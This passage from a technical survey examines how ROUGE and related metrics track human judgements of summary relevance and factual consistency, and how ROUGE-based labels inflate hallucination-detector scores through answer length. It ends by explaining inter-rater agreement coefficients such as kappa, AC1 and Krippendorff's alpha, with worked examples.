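| BERTScore | 0.22 | 0.38 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| BARTScore (fine-tuned) | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| SummaC | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| FactCC | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

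ROUGE-1 tracked relevance better than any other score they tried, on both kinds of document. None of the ROUGE scores had a statistically significant correlation with factual consistency. The scores that did best on consistency all use the source document. SummaC, like FactCC, is an entailment classifier. BARTScore measures how likely BART would be to write the summary if it had the document in front of it. For a summary of m words, it is

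(1/m) × Σ log p(word t | earlier words, document),

so a word that BART finds surprising lowers the average. (Strictly, BART works with pieces of words.) Fine-tuning BART first on summaries of the same kind raised the correlation with consistency on both collections.

Koh and colleagues suggest that ROUGE did well on relevance because long documents tend to use formal language. A report on a federal programme has to repeat the programme's name and the standard terms, so two good summaries of it will share many words. Koh and colleagues warn that ROUGE may do worse where systems paraphrase more freely. Their own results fit this, since the correlation was much lower for the papers, which needed more paraphrasing than the reports.

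The way they defined relevance probably helped too. The raters checked how many of the reference's ideas appeared in the summary, which is similar to measuring word overlap with ROUGE. A summary that included an important finding missing from the reference would get no credit for it under either method. The result therefore shows that ROUGE can stand in for a person comparing two summaries, but not that it can measure whether a summary covers what matters in the document.

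The choice of systems may also have widened the gap between the two qualities. Half of them received sentences that the researchers had picked from the document to maximize ROUGE-2 with the reference, which is help no real system would get. This raised both ROUGE and relevance, but the picked sentences didn't follow on from one another, and the systems that received them often made more factual errors than those that read the document from the beginning. On average, 35 percent of the paper summaries and 81 percent of the report summaries contained at least one factual error.

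ROUGE also missed some differences in relevance. Raters found PEGASUS considerably better than BART on both qualities, although the two had similar ROUGE scores.

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same ratings in *LLM-ReSum*, apparently comparing the twelve systems' averages. On the government reports, ROUGE-2 had a Kendall's tau of 0.55 with coverage (their name for relevance) and −0.06 with accuracy. The split was less clear on the papers, at 0.36 and 0.30, neither statistically significant. They describe their evaluation as reference-free, so they may have calculated ROUGE against the source document, which would make their figures hard to compare with Koh's.

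Nguyen and colleagues also had three raters judge summaries of 30 patents. ROUGE-1 correlated with accuracy (tau = 0.80), which they attributed to legal wording, where replacing a term can change what a patent covers. Koh makes a similar argument about formal language. But the correlation wasn't statistically significant with so few systems. Several of those systems also copied long passages from the patents, which tends to keep a summary accurate and can raise ROUGE.

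### Checking each sentence against the document

BARTScore and most similar scores have a practical problem with long documents, which is that they can read only the first part. Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, got around this by scoring one summary sentence at a time:

1. Turn every sentence in the summary and the document into a vector.
2. For each summary sentence, find the three document sentences with the most similar vectors, and add the sentence before and after each one.
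3. Calculate BARTScore for the summary sentence against each of the three passages, and keep the highest result.
4. Average these results over the whole summary.

To test the method, six experts checked summaries of 15 medical papers and 15 arXiv papers, mostly in physics. Three systems had each summarized every paper, and the experts judged three sentences from each summary as supported or not. The table gives Kendall's tau between each score and the experts' ratings. The last column uses LongEval, an earlier set of ratings for 40 summaries of medical papers.

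| Score | Medical papers | arXiv papers | LongEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| BARTScore | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| LongDocFACTScore | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Bishop and colleagues calculated ROUGE against the source document, not a reference summary. Used this way, ROUGE-2 mostly measures copying, which usually keeps a summary faithful. This is why ROUGE appears to do better here than in Koh's study.

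LongDocFACTScore's lead in the first two columns may be partly due to how the experts worked. For each sentence, they saw only two short passages from the paper, which the researchers had chosen by vector similarity, much as the score does. If the search missed the relevant passage, the experts' ratings and the score would both have left it out. The LongEval raters considered the entire paper, and LongDocFACTScore barely beat ROUGE-2 on their ratings.

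*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) later found that such scores also react to changes that shouldn't affect accuracy. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite summaries of stories, court judgments and computer science papers in seven such ways, for example with synonyms or logically equivalent negations. They then ran six newer scores with the same kind of passage search. All six changed to some degree, although MiniCheck, a model trained to check sentences against a source, changed very little except on negations. An unstable score could still catch many errors, but a small difference between two summaries' scores may reflect only their wording.

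### What happened with newer models

Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, repeated the comparison on 2,079 answers from seven language models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Raters saw each answer next to a reference and judged whether it was correct and informative. The results depended heavily on the kind of question:

| Questions | Spearman's rho, ROUGE-L | Spearman's rho, GPT-4o as judge |
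|---|---|---|
| Factual questions from Wikipedia pages | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Ambiguous factual questions | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Open questions from Yahoo! Answers | −0.08 | 0.85 |

On the Wikipedia questions, ROUGE-L did slightly better than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o had detailed instructions. Narrow factual questions, unlike open ones, have few right answers, so a wrong answer will usually lack some of the reference's words.

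This matches the relevance result in Koh's study. In long text, ROUGE measures how much of the reference's content an answer covers in similar words, so it can be a fair guide to correctness when a correct answer must give that content. It works poorly when an answer can be correct in some other way. It also works poorly when an answer covers everything but adds a false claim, because one wrong word hardly changes the score of a long text.

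Xian and colleagues also found that ROUGE-L fell as answers got longer, whereas Krishna and colleagues had found that longer answers scored higher. These findings can both be true because extra words raise the score of a text that is short for its reference and lower the score of one that is already long enough. In the same way, the second copy of the sky question raised F1 and the third lowered it.

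*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2024) made the task harder by pairing answers of similar quality. Annotators with relevant training compared 7,323 pairs in English and Chinese, judging mainly factual accuracy and completeness against a reference, and could call a tie. ROUGE-1 matched their verdict 52.6 percent of the time, averaged over the two languages, and length alone matched it 47.7 percent of the time. GPT-4o reached 57.5 percent, and OpenAI's o1-mini, the best model in the main comparison, reached 60.9 percent. Language models therefore had a modest advantage over word overlap when the answers were similar in quality.

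The most recent test uses much stronger models. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had professionals grade six systems, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, on 413 long business questions. The professionals graded reasoning, clarity and practicality as well as factual accuracy. By their standard, the best system solved 57 percent of the questions and the worst 18 percent.

Arnal and colleagues also compared the experts' grading with common automatic scores. They conclude that the automatic scores are inadequate for open questions like these, and that human graders are the better choice.

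## Hallucination detectors graded by ROUGE

Researchers also use ROUGE to test hallucination detectors, programs that estimate how likely a model's answer is to be false. Most detectors look for signs of uncertainty in the model rather than checking the answer against evidence. Testing a detector requires a large set of answers already labelled true or false. Human labels are expensive, so many studies use ROUGE to label the answers instead. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) investigated how much this distorts the results.

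Under the usual rule, an answer counts as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L F1 with the reference is below 0.3. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) used this cut-off and checked it by hand on 200 answers from each of two question sets. The labels were right for 96 percent of the trivia answers and 89 percent of the answers to questions about a passage. But the answers came from OPT, an older model, and the trivia prompt included ten example answers, each a few words long.

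Newer chat models often reply in full sentences, even when the prompt asks them to be brief. Janiak and colleagues give three examples of what then goes wrong:

| Question | Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L | Label from ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 0.15 | Hallucination |
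| What is one element a topographic map shows? | Relief | Elevation | 0.00 | Hallucination |
| How many episodes are in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | Correct |

All three labels are wrong. The first error, in which a true answer fails because it is too long, was the most frequent kind. Suppose an answer of n words contains all r words of the reference in the right order. Its recall is 1 and its precision is r/n, so

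F1 = 2r ÷ (n + r),

which stays at 0.3 or above only while n is at most 5⅔ times r. With a one-word reference like "1813", any answer of six words or more is a "hallucination". In the question sets that researchers commonly use for this work, most references are only one or two words long, as Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*.

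### ROUGE flagged most of the true answers

To compare ROUGE with human judgement, Janiak and colleagues took 200 answers that a small model, Mistral 7B, gave to real Google queries. Three raters judged each answer correct, incorrect or a refusal, and the team counted refusals as incorrect. The raters were unpaid volunteers from the researchers' circles, but they agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.799 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, also labelled the answers, given the question and the reference answer.

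Precision and recall now describe the labels rather than the word matches inside ROUGE:

- precision = false answers flagged ÷ all answers flagged
- recall = false answers flagged ÷ all false answers

| Labels from | Answers flagged | False answers among them | Precision | Recall | Kappa with raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 167 | 67 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| Judge model | 91 | 67 | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

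(Janiak and colleagues report only the ratios. The counts follow from them, if 70 of the 200 answers were false.)

ROUGE and the judge model each caught 67 of the 70 false answers, but ROUGE also wrongly flagged 100 of the 130 true answers, while the judge model flagged 24.

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues correctly write that ROUGE has high recall and low precision, but a paragraph later they write that it misses many critical errors "despite its high precision". An earlier preprint had the mistake in both places, and the published version corrects only the first. The figures are the same in both versions.

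The team also deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge model disagreed, because they wanted to study ROUGE's failures. The counts imply that between 76 and 130 of the 200 answers were disagreements. ROUGE's precision on ordinary answers is therefore probably higher than 0.401. Over three full question sets, if the judge model's labels are treated as correct, it was 0.63 for Mistral's answers and 0.73 for those of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

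### Detectors looked worse with better labels

A detector gives each answer a suspicion score, and researchers usually summarize its performance by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Zhang and colleagues also used for paraphrases. Here, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Suppose three true answers score 1, 2 and 4, and two false answers score 3 and 5. The false answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

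Janiak and colleagues calculated the AUROC of several detectors twice, once with ROUGE labels and once with labels from the judge model. The detectors included:

- Perplexity, which measures how surprising the model found its own words. It is exp(−(1/L) × Σ log p), where L is the number of words (strictly, tokens, which can be pieces of words) and p is the probability the model gave each one. If every word had a probability of 1/4, perplexity is 4.
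- Semantic entropy, which has the model answer the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. It is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each group. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of the three separate answers is 0.94, but it falls to 0.33 when the two Paris answers form one group.
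- Eigenscore and eRank, which use the vectors inside the model. Eigenscore measures how consistent they are across repeated answers, and eRank measures how spread out they are.

The table shows results for the Google queries, using a prompt that asked for brief answers but gave no examples. The last row is based only on answer length.

| Detector | Mistral: ROUGE labels | Mistral: judge labels | Llama: ROUGE labels | Llama: judge labels |
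|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

With ROUGE labels, answer length beat every real detector on both models. With judge labels, semantic entropy came first.

The paper's abstract gives the largest fall, perplexity's on Mistral, as 45.9 percent, which is the drop (0.268) divided by the lower of the two scores. Dividing by the starting score, as is usual, gives about 31 percent. Neither percentage means much, though, because guessing scores 0.5 rather than 0. Perplexity's apparent advantage over guessing fell by about three-quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

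Most of the other falls were smaller. The main results cover six detectors, two models and three question sets, and in 8 of these 36 comparisons the detector did better with judge labels than with ROUGE labels. Some of the differences may be noise, since Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a detector's AUROC can reach 0.04 when a single judge model supplies the labels. Perplexity's change on Llama, from 0.709 to 0.700, is much smaller than that, but its fall on Mistral is much larger.

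However, Mistral's AUROC of 0.852 for perplexity may mean that *low* perplexity went with a hallucination label, the reverse of how the detector is supposed to work. None of the paper's AUROC values is below 0.5, although many are very close to it, which suggests that the team read each detector in whichever direction worked better. The team also reports that Mistral's longer answers tended to have lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.42), and ROUGE labels long answers as hallucinations.

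The prompt also affected the gap between ROUGE and the judge model. ROUGE accepted only 7.8 percent of Mistral's answers to the Google queries, while the judge model accepted 39.0 percent. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, ROUGE accepted 20.9 percent and the judge model 35.8 percent. Perplexity's AUROC still fell when the labels changed, but by less, from 0.804 to 0.632. Some of ROUGE's errors therefore came from the format of the answers, and a better prompt can reduce them.

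### Why long answers distort the results

Bad labels don't always flatter a detector. If the labelling method makes mistakes at random, they pull every detector towards 0.5. With equal numbers of true and false answers and a share p of labels flipped at random, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74 and one with an AUROC of 0.70 scores 0.66, so the better detector still ranks higher.

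ROUGE's labeling mistakes are more harmful when they depend on the answer's length, because many detectors' scores depend on length too. In the example with five answers, suppose the true answer with a suspicion score of 4 is a long one. Its length causes both the detector's high score and ROUGE's label of hallucination. The answers labeled true now have scores of 1 and 2, and those labeled false have 3, 4 and 5. The AUROC rises from 0.83 to a perfect 1 because the detector and ROUGE make the same mistake.

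Janiak and colleagues found that the scores of two detectors, Eigenscore and eRank, correlated with answer length on Mistral at 0.89 and 0.80. They also found that ROUGE consistently scored answers of more than 100 tokens below 0.3, whether they were true or false. This follows from how ROUGE is calculated, since a 100-word answer can reach 0.3 only if the reference has at least 18 words.

False answers tend to be longer than true ones, but length is only a weak clue that an answer is false. In one of the team's experiments, the false answers to a prompt asking for brevity were on average more than twice as long as the true ones. On Mistral, length had an AUROC of 0.634 with judge labels, which ROUGE labels inflated to 0.934.

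In another experiment, the team repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made them longer without adding any information. With one repetition, the AUROC on the Google queries rose from 0.852 to 0.935, and with four it reached 0.964. It rose on the other two question sets as well. Janiak and colleagues don't name the detector, although the starting values on two of the three sets match perplexity's. The likely explanation is that repetition pushes more true answers below the threshold, so that the ROUGE labels come closer to a plain test of length, which a length-sensitive detector can easily match. (Repetition raised ROUGE-L in Krishna's study because the references there were whole paragraphs. A reference of one or two words has nothing more to match.)

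Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) independently found the same length effect in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They tested eight detection methods on four models and four question sets, using seven ways of labelling the answers. Counting words or characters did about as well as real detectors when the labels came from word overlap or vector similarity, but ranked last when judge models supplied the labels.

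A researcher can also, knowingly or not, make a detection method look better by choosing labels that favor it. Ielanskyi and colleagues ranked 14 detection methods using the average of several judge models' labels, and perplexity finished in the top three 12.5 percent of the time. When they picked whichever labelling rule suited perplexity best, the figure rose to 44.4 percent.

### ROUGE did better than most of the alternatives

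ROUGE was not necessarily the worst choice among automatic scores. Janiak and colleagues also tested how well five scores separated the answers the judge model labeled correct from those it labeled incorrect. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the three question sets. SummaC is the entailment classifier from Koh's study of long summaries, and UniEval is a model trained to evaluate text.

| Score | Llama, no examples | Llama, five examples | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, five examples |
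|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.921 | 0.825 | 0.878 |
| UniEval | 0.830 | 0.933 | 0.706 | 0.801 |
| SummaC | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.778 | 0.795 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.848 | 0.730 | 0.770 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.536 | 0.682 | 0.627 |

ROUGE came first in three of the four columns and a close second in the fourth, and it beat BERTScore and BLEU in all four. So replacing ROUGE with a newer similarity score would not have solved the problem.

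These figures also suggest that much of the error comes from using a fixed threshold. AUROC doesn't use a threshold, and by that measure ROUGE usually gave correct answers higher scores than incorrect ones. A threshold of 0.3 loses much of this information when a model is wordy. Santilli and colleagues found that the best threshold varied with the question set and with how verbose the answers were, so it is hard to choose a better one.

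They had more success with ROUGE-L recall, which ignores answer length. They collected four human ratings for each of 450 answers. Judge models' verdicts matched the ratings most closely, followed by a rule that accepted an answer only if its recall was 1. That rule accepts the long sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* because it contains "1813". But it would also accept "1811, 1812 or 1813", so a model could pass by listing several guesses.

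### Short answers and long text

Janiak and colleagues studied short answers and recommend testing other tasks. The length problem probably carries over to long text in some form, but the 0.3 threshold makes little sense there. In Krishna's study of paragraph-length answers, even the human answers with the highest ROUGE-L averaged only 0.262, so the rule would label many good answers as hallucinations. It would also accept a long answer that copied its reference except for one reversed finding.

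ROUGE mostly rejected true answers when the references were one word long, but with long references it is more likely to accept false claims.

The advantage of judge models on short answers may not fully carry over to long ones either. Santilli and colleagues told their raters to compare each answer with the reference, not to use their own knowledge, and to accept extra details that didn't contradict the reference. Raters following those rules would accept "*Pride and Prejudice*, Austen's first published novel, came out in 1813", although *Sense and Sensibility* came out two years earlier. An unchecked detail like this matters little when the question is about a date, but a long answer consists largely of such details.

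Answer length may also stop being a useful clue to errors when answers are longer. Janiak and colleagues asked a model the same questions with prompts that called for different amounts of detail. Accuracy fell from 69.7 percent with the briefest prompt to 60.4 percent with the most detailed one, so longer answers contained more errors. But with the detailed prompt, the average lengths of true and false answers differed by less than 1 percent. A detector that had done well on short answers by measuring length could not have told them apart.

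A single true-or-false label is also too coarse for a paragraph that is partly right. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore checked each claim separately. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, then split the biographies automatically into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The detector measured whether those answers agreed in meaning with one another and with the original claim. To test it, the researchers labelled all 150 claims true or false by hand.

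## How agreement between raters is measured, and why it can be near zero

A test of ROUGE against human judgement is only as reliable as the human ratings. If two people's ratings of the same summaries are unrelated, no score can match both. Researchers therefore ask several people to rate the same texts and report an agreement coefficient, which measures how much the ratings agree beyond chance. This coefficient can be close to zero even when the ratings look almost the same.

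Hussain and Nielbo (2026) report an extreme example in *The Coverage Illusion*. They studied a system that answers questions by searching about 240,000 articles in the Danish National Encyclopedia and passing the results to a language model. Three raters scored 100 of its answers from 1 to 5 on three qualities. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

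| Quality | Mean rating | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the retrieved articles | 4.78 | 0.01 |
| Relevance of the answer to the question | 4.18 | 0.50 |
| Relevance of the retrieved articles | 4.21 | 0.60 |

All three raters evidently thought the answers were very faithful, but their faithfulness scores agreed barely more than they would have if shuffled randomly among the answers.

### Cohen's kappa

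The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. But raters can agree often by chance. Suppose two people label claims as supported or unsupported without reading them, and each picks "supported" 95 percent of the time. They will both pick "supported" for 90.25 percent of claims and "unsupported" for 0.25 percent, so their raw agreement will be about 90.5 percent.

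The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced a correction for this in 1960. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

To get the expected agreement, you multiply the two raters' shares for each category and add up the products, as in the example above. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree exactly as often as expected, and negative if they agree less often than expected.

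The table shows three ways two raters could agree on 90 of 100 claims. In each row, each rater calls five of the ten claims they disagree on "unsupported". The last column gives another coefficient, Gwet's AC1.

| Both say supported | Both say unsupported | They disagree | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

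In the first row, each rater calls half the claims supported. The expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. In the last row, each rater calls 95 claims supported. The expected agreement is now 0.905, slightly more than the observed 0.90, so kappa is −0.005/0.095 = −0.05.

The last row describes a real failure, not a quirk of the formula. Each rater flagged five claims as unsupported, but they had no flagged claims in common. If they were meant to find the false claims in a long answer, they gave completely different results.

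Kappa also depends on how common unsupported claims are, even if the raters' accuracy stays the same. Suppose two raters each judge 85 percent of claims correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 74.5 percent of claims, whatever share of the claims is unsupported. But their kappa will be 0.49 if half the claims are unsupported and 0.15 if only 5 percent are.

This makes kappa hard to interpret when raters check modern systems, whose claims are mostly true. As models improve and make fewer errors, kappa tends to fall even if the raters are as good as before.

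### The dispute over AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 because of this problem. It has the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For two categories, that estimate is

expected agreement = 2 × s × (1 − s),

where s is the average share of claims that the raters call supported. In the first row of the table, s is 0.50 and the expected agreement is 0.50, so AC1 equals kappa. In the last row, s is 0.95 and the expected agreement is only 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095)/0.905 = 0.89.

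Gwet reasons that raters guess only when an item is hard. If they had guessed on most of the claims, their labels would have been more evenly split. A large majority of "supported" labels therefore suggests that they were mostly judging the claims, so little of their agreement was luck. On this view, kappa treats too much real agreement as chance.

However, a large majority of "supported" ratings can also come from raters' habit of giving that answer. The two people who never read the claims and said "supported" 95 percent of the time would have a kappa of 0. Their AC1 would be (0.905 − 0.095)/0.905, or about 0.90, slightly higher than the AC1 in the last row of the table.

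AC1 also changes with the mix of claims. For the two raters who are right 85 percent of the time, it rises from 0.49 to about 0.63 as the share of unsupported claims falls from 50 to 5 percent.

The choice of coefficient depends on what the ratings are for. AC1 more closely reflects how often two raters give the same verdict, while kappa more closely reflects whether they can tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which usually matters more when looking for factual errors. When AC1 is high and kappa is near zero, the raters agreed on most claims but can't be relied on to find the exceptions.

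### Graded scales and more than two raters

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally, so on a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 is as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, gives each disagreement a penalty:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed average penalty ÷ expected average penalty).

Linear weights set the penalty for a disagreement to the number of steps between the two ratings, and quadratic weights set it to the square of that number. The penalty for ratings of 1 and 5 is therefore 4 times the penalty for ratings of 4 and 5 under linear weights, and 16 times under quadratic weights.

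Cohen's kappa is for two raters. Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, allows more, as long as every item has the same number of ratings, though the raters can differ from item to item. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree. For example, if two raters call a claim supported and a third calls it unsupported, one pair out of three agrees. Expected agreement is calculated from the pooled labels of all the raters.

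Pooling the raters' labels to estimate chance agreement changes the results even with two raters. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 claims and each calls 50 supported. Cohen's kappa, which does not pool the labels, is 0.20. If they still agree on 60 but one calls 70 supported and the other only 30, Cohen's kappa rises to 0.31, because raters with such different habits would agree less often by chance. It is odd that having different standards raises their score when they agree no more often. A coefficient that pools the labels gives 0.20 in both cases.

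### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar, developed alpha for content analysis, in which trained readers sort texts into categories. It also pools the ratings, and it works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with several types of scale. The definition is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement).

Observed disagreement is the average difference between two ratings of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between any two ratings in the data, whichever items they belong to. Alpha gives more weight to items with more ratings and leaves out items with only one.

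The scale type determines what "difference" means. On a nominal scale, which has no order, any two different ratings have a difference of 1. On an interval scale, which has equal steps, the difference is the squared distance between the ratings. On an ordinal scale, which has an order but not necessarily equal steps, the difference depends on how many ratings in the data lie between the two.

Suppose two raters score five texts and give the pairs (1, 2), (2, 2), (3, 4), (4, 4) and (5, 5). Two of the five pairs differ, each by one step, so the observed disagreement is 2/5 = 0.40 on both a nominal and an interval scale. The ten ratings can form 45 different pairs:

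- Nominal: 38 of the 45 pairs differ, so the expected disagreement is 38/45 = 0.84, and alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.84 = 0.53.
- Interval: the squared distances in the 45 pairs add up to 176, so the expected disagreement is 176/45 = 3.91, and alpha is 1 − 0.40/3.91 = 0.90.

On an ordinal scale, alpha is 0.91. The ratings are the same in each calculation, but the interval alpha is higher because the raters differed by only one step on a scale where they could have differed by four. A paper that reports alpha without the scale type therefore leaves out information readers need to interpret it.

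Now suppose the five pairs are (4, 5), (5, 5), (5, 4), (5, 5) and (5, 5). Again two pairs differ by one step, so the observed disagreement is still 0.40. But eight of the ten ratings are now 5s, so two ratings drawn at random usually match, and the expected disagreement falls to 0.36. The interval alpha drops from 0.90 to 1 − 0.40/0.36, or about −0.13, even though the raters disagreed no more than before.

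### What happened in the encyclopedia study

Hussain and Nielbo attribute their alpha of 0.01 to the faithfulness ratings clustering near 5, which makes the expected disagreement very small. They conclude that the coefficient reflects the distribution of the scores rather than real disagreement, and add that even perfectly consistent raters would get an alpha near 0 if almost every item had the same rating.

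When raters agree perfectly, their observed disagreement is 0, so alpha is 1 however small the expected disagreement is. The only exception is when every rating in the data is identical, because the formula then divides 0 by 0 and alpha is undefined.

A mean of 4.78 over 300 ratings means the raters took off 66 points in total from the maximum of 5. Suppose they gave 66 ratings of 4 and 234 of 5. Alpha would be 1 if all three raters gave their 4s to the same 22 answers, but about 0 if they scattered them at random. Even in the random case, two raters would give the same score to about 66 percent of the answers and differ by only one point on the rest.

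The mean is the same in both cases, so a high mean alone can't produce an alpha of 0.01. The raters must also have marked down largely different answers. The finding that the answers were generally faithful still holds, because nearly all the ratings were high. But one rater's low score did little to predict whether another would find a fault in the same answer.

### Small disagreements can score worse than large ones

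In two other studies from 2026, the coefficient gave little indication of how large the disagreements were. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract evidence from fact-checking articles and write justifications for the articles' verdicts. Two raters scored the results for 50 German claims from 0 to 10, in half-point steps. They had first worked through examples together and been instructed to use the whole scale.

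The table includes AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses.

| Quality | Alpha | AC2 | Average difference (points) | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence: correctness | 0.073 | 0.734 | 0.75 | 76% |
| Evidence: coherence | 0.248 | 0.877 | 0.48 | 90% |
| Evidence: completeness | 0.138 | 0.653 | 1.30 | 46% |
| Justification: correctness | 0.419 | 0.764 | 0.73 | 76% |
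| Justification: coherence | −0.043 | 0.822 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Justification: completeness | 0.108 | 0.733 | 1.32 | 56% |

The raters' scores were closest on the coherence of the justifications, differing by less than half a point on average, yet that quality has the lowest alpha. For correctness, the average difference is almost the same for the evidence and the justifications, but alpha is 0.073 for the evidence and 0.419 for the justifications, probably because the justifications varied more in correctness.

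Hüsünbeyi and colleagues conclude that the low alphas reflect a narrow range of scores rather than serious disagreement. The raters didn't seriously disagree about coherence, but an alpha just below zero means that their scores differed about as much as randomly paired scores would have. The 92 percent figure therefore doesn't show that the raters could tell a more coherent justification from a less coherent one. The high AC2 doesn't show this either, because it uses quadratic weights. If these run over the full 0-to-10 scale, a one-point gap still gets 99 percent of full credit.

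The way they calculated agreement may also have lowered alpha. For each claim, they averaged each rater's scores across three models' outputs before comparing the two raters. This removes the differences between the models, which the ratings were meant to measure.

In the other study, *LOOMSUM* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026), the disagreements were much larger and alpha was higher. Three raters scored claims from summaries of financial reports on a scale from 1 (unsupported) to 5 (fully supported). They judged whether the numbers were right, whether the source supported the analysis, and whether the summary linked each number to the right explanation.

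| What raters checked | Claims | All three identical | All within one step | Ordinal alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 167 | 69.5% | 76.0% | 0.595 |
| Analysis | 171 | 71.9% | 75.4% | 0.479 |
| Links between them | 139 | 74.8% | 80.6% | 0.532 |

The raters gave identical ratings most often for the links, but alpha is highest for the numbers. Zhou and colleagues point out that alpha, unlike exact agreement, corrects for chance and takes the order of the steps into account.

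The third and fourth columns are surprisingly close. For the analysis, all three ratings were identical for 71.9 percent of claims, and allowing a gap of one step adds only 3.5 percentage points. In the remaining 24.6 percent, about 42 claims, at least two raters were two or more steps apart. So the raters usually either agreed completely or disagreed substantially about whether the source supported the claim, and seldom differed by just one step, such as between a 4 and a 5.

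These disagreements are worse than the half-point gaps over coherence, yet alpha is about 0.5 rather than 0. The claims probably ranged from fully supported to plainly unsupported, which makes the expected disagreement large. You can therefore use alpha to compare two studies' raters only if the texts varied to a similar degree.

### Agreement on words, texts and systems

Agreement also depends on what the raters are being compared on. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, tested models that turn data into text, such as weather forecasts, ice hockey reports and descriptions of phones. Three of the researchers marked every error in 240 outputs, 60 from each of four systems, and gave each error a type:

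- an incorrect fact contradicts the data
- a "not checkable" statement has no basis in the data
- a misleading statement suggests something false without saying it, such as "used to be an actor" about someone who still is one
- "other" covers problems such as bad grammar and repetition

They then calculated alpha for the labels on individual tokens (words or pieces of words), for the number of errors in each text, and for each system's average number of errors.

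| Type of error | Tokens | Texts | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.369 | 0.578 | 0.902 |
| Incorrect fact | 0.370 | 0.549 | 0.810 |
| Not checkable | 0.399 | 0.530 | 0.498 |
| Misleading | 0.020 | 0.033 | −0.072 |
| Other | 0.342 | 0.710 | 0.871 |

Token agreement is low partly because raters mark the same error differently. If the battery capacity is wrong, one rater may select "5000 mAh" and another "Li-Ion 5000 mAh". Counting the errors in each text removes this problem but hides cases where two raters found different errors. If one rater marks only a date and the other only a name, their counts still match.

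Averaging over a system's outputs raises agreement further, much as it raised ROUGE's correlation with human ratings in the news studies. The systems also differed widely, averaging from 0.22 to 4.47 errors per ice hockey report, which makes the expected disagreement large. An alpha of 0.902 is good evidence that the raters agreed on which systems made more errors, but not that they agreed on which statements were wrong.

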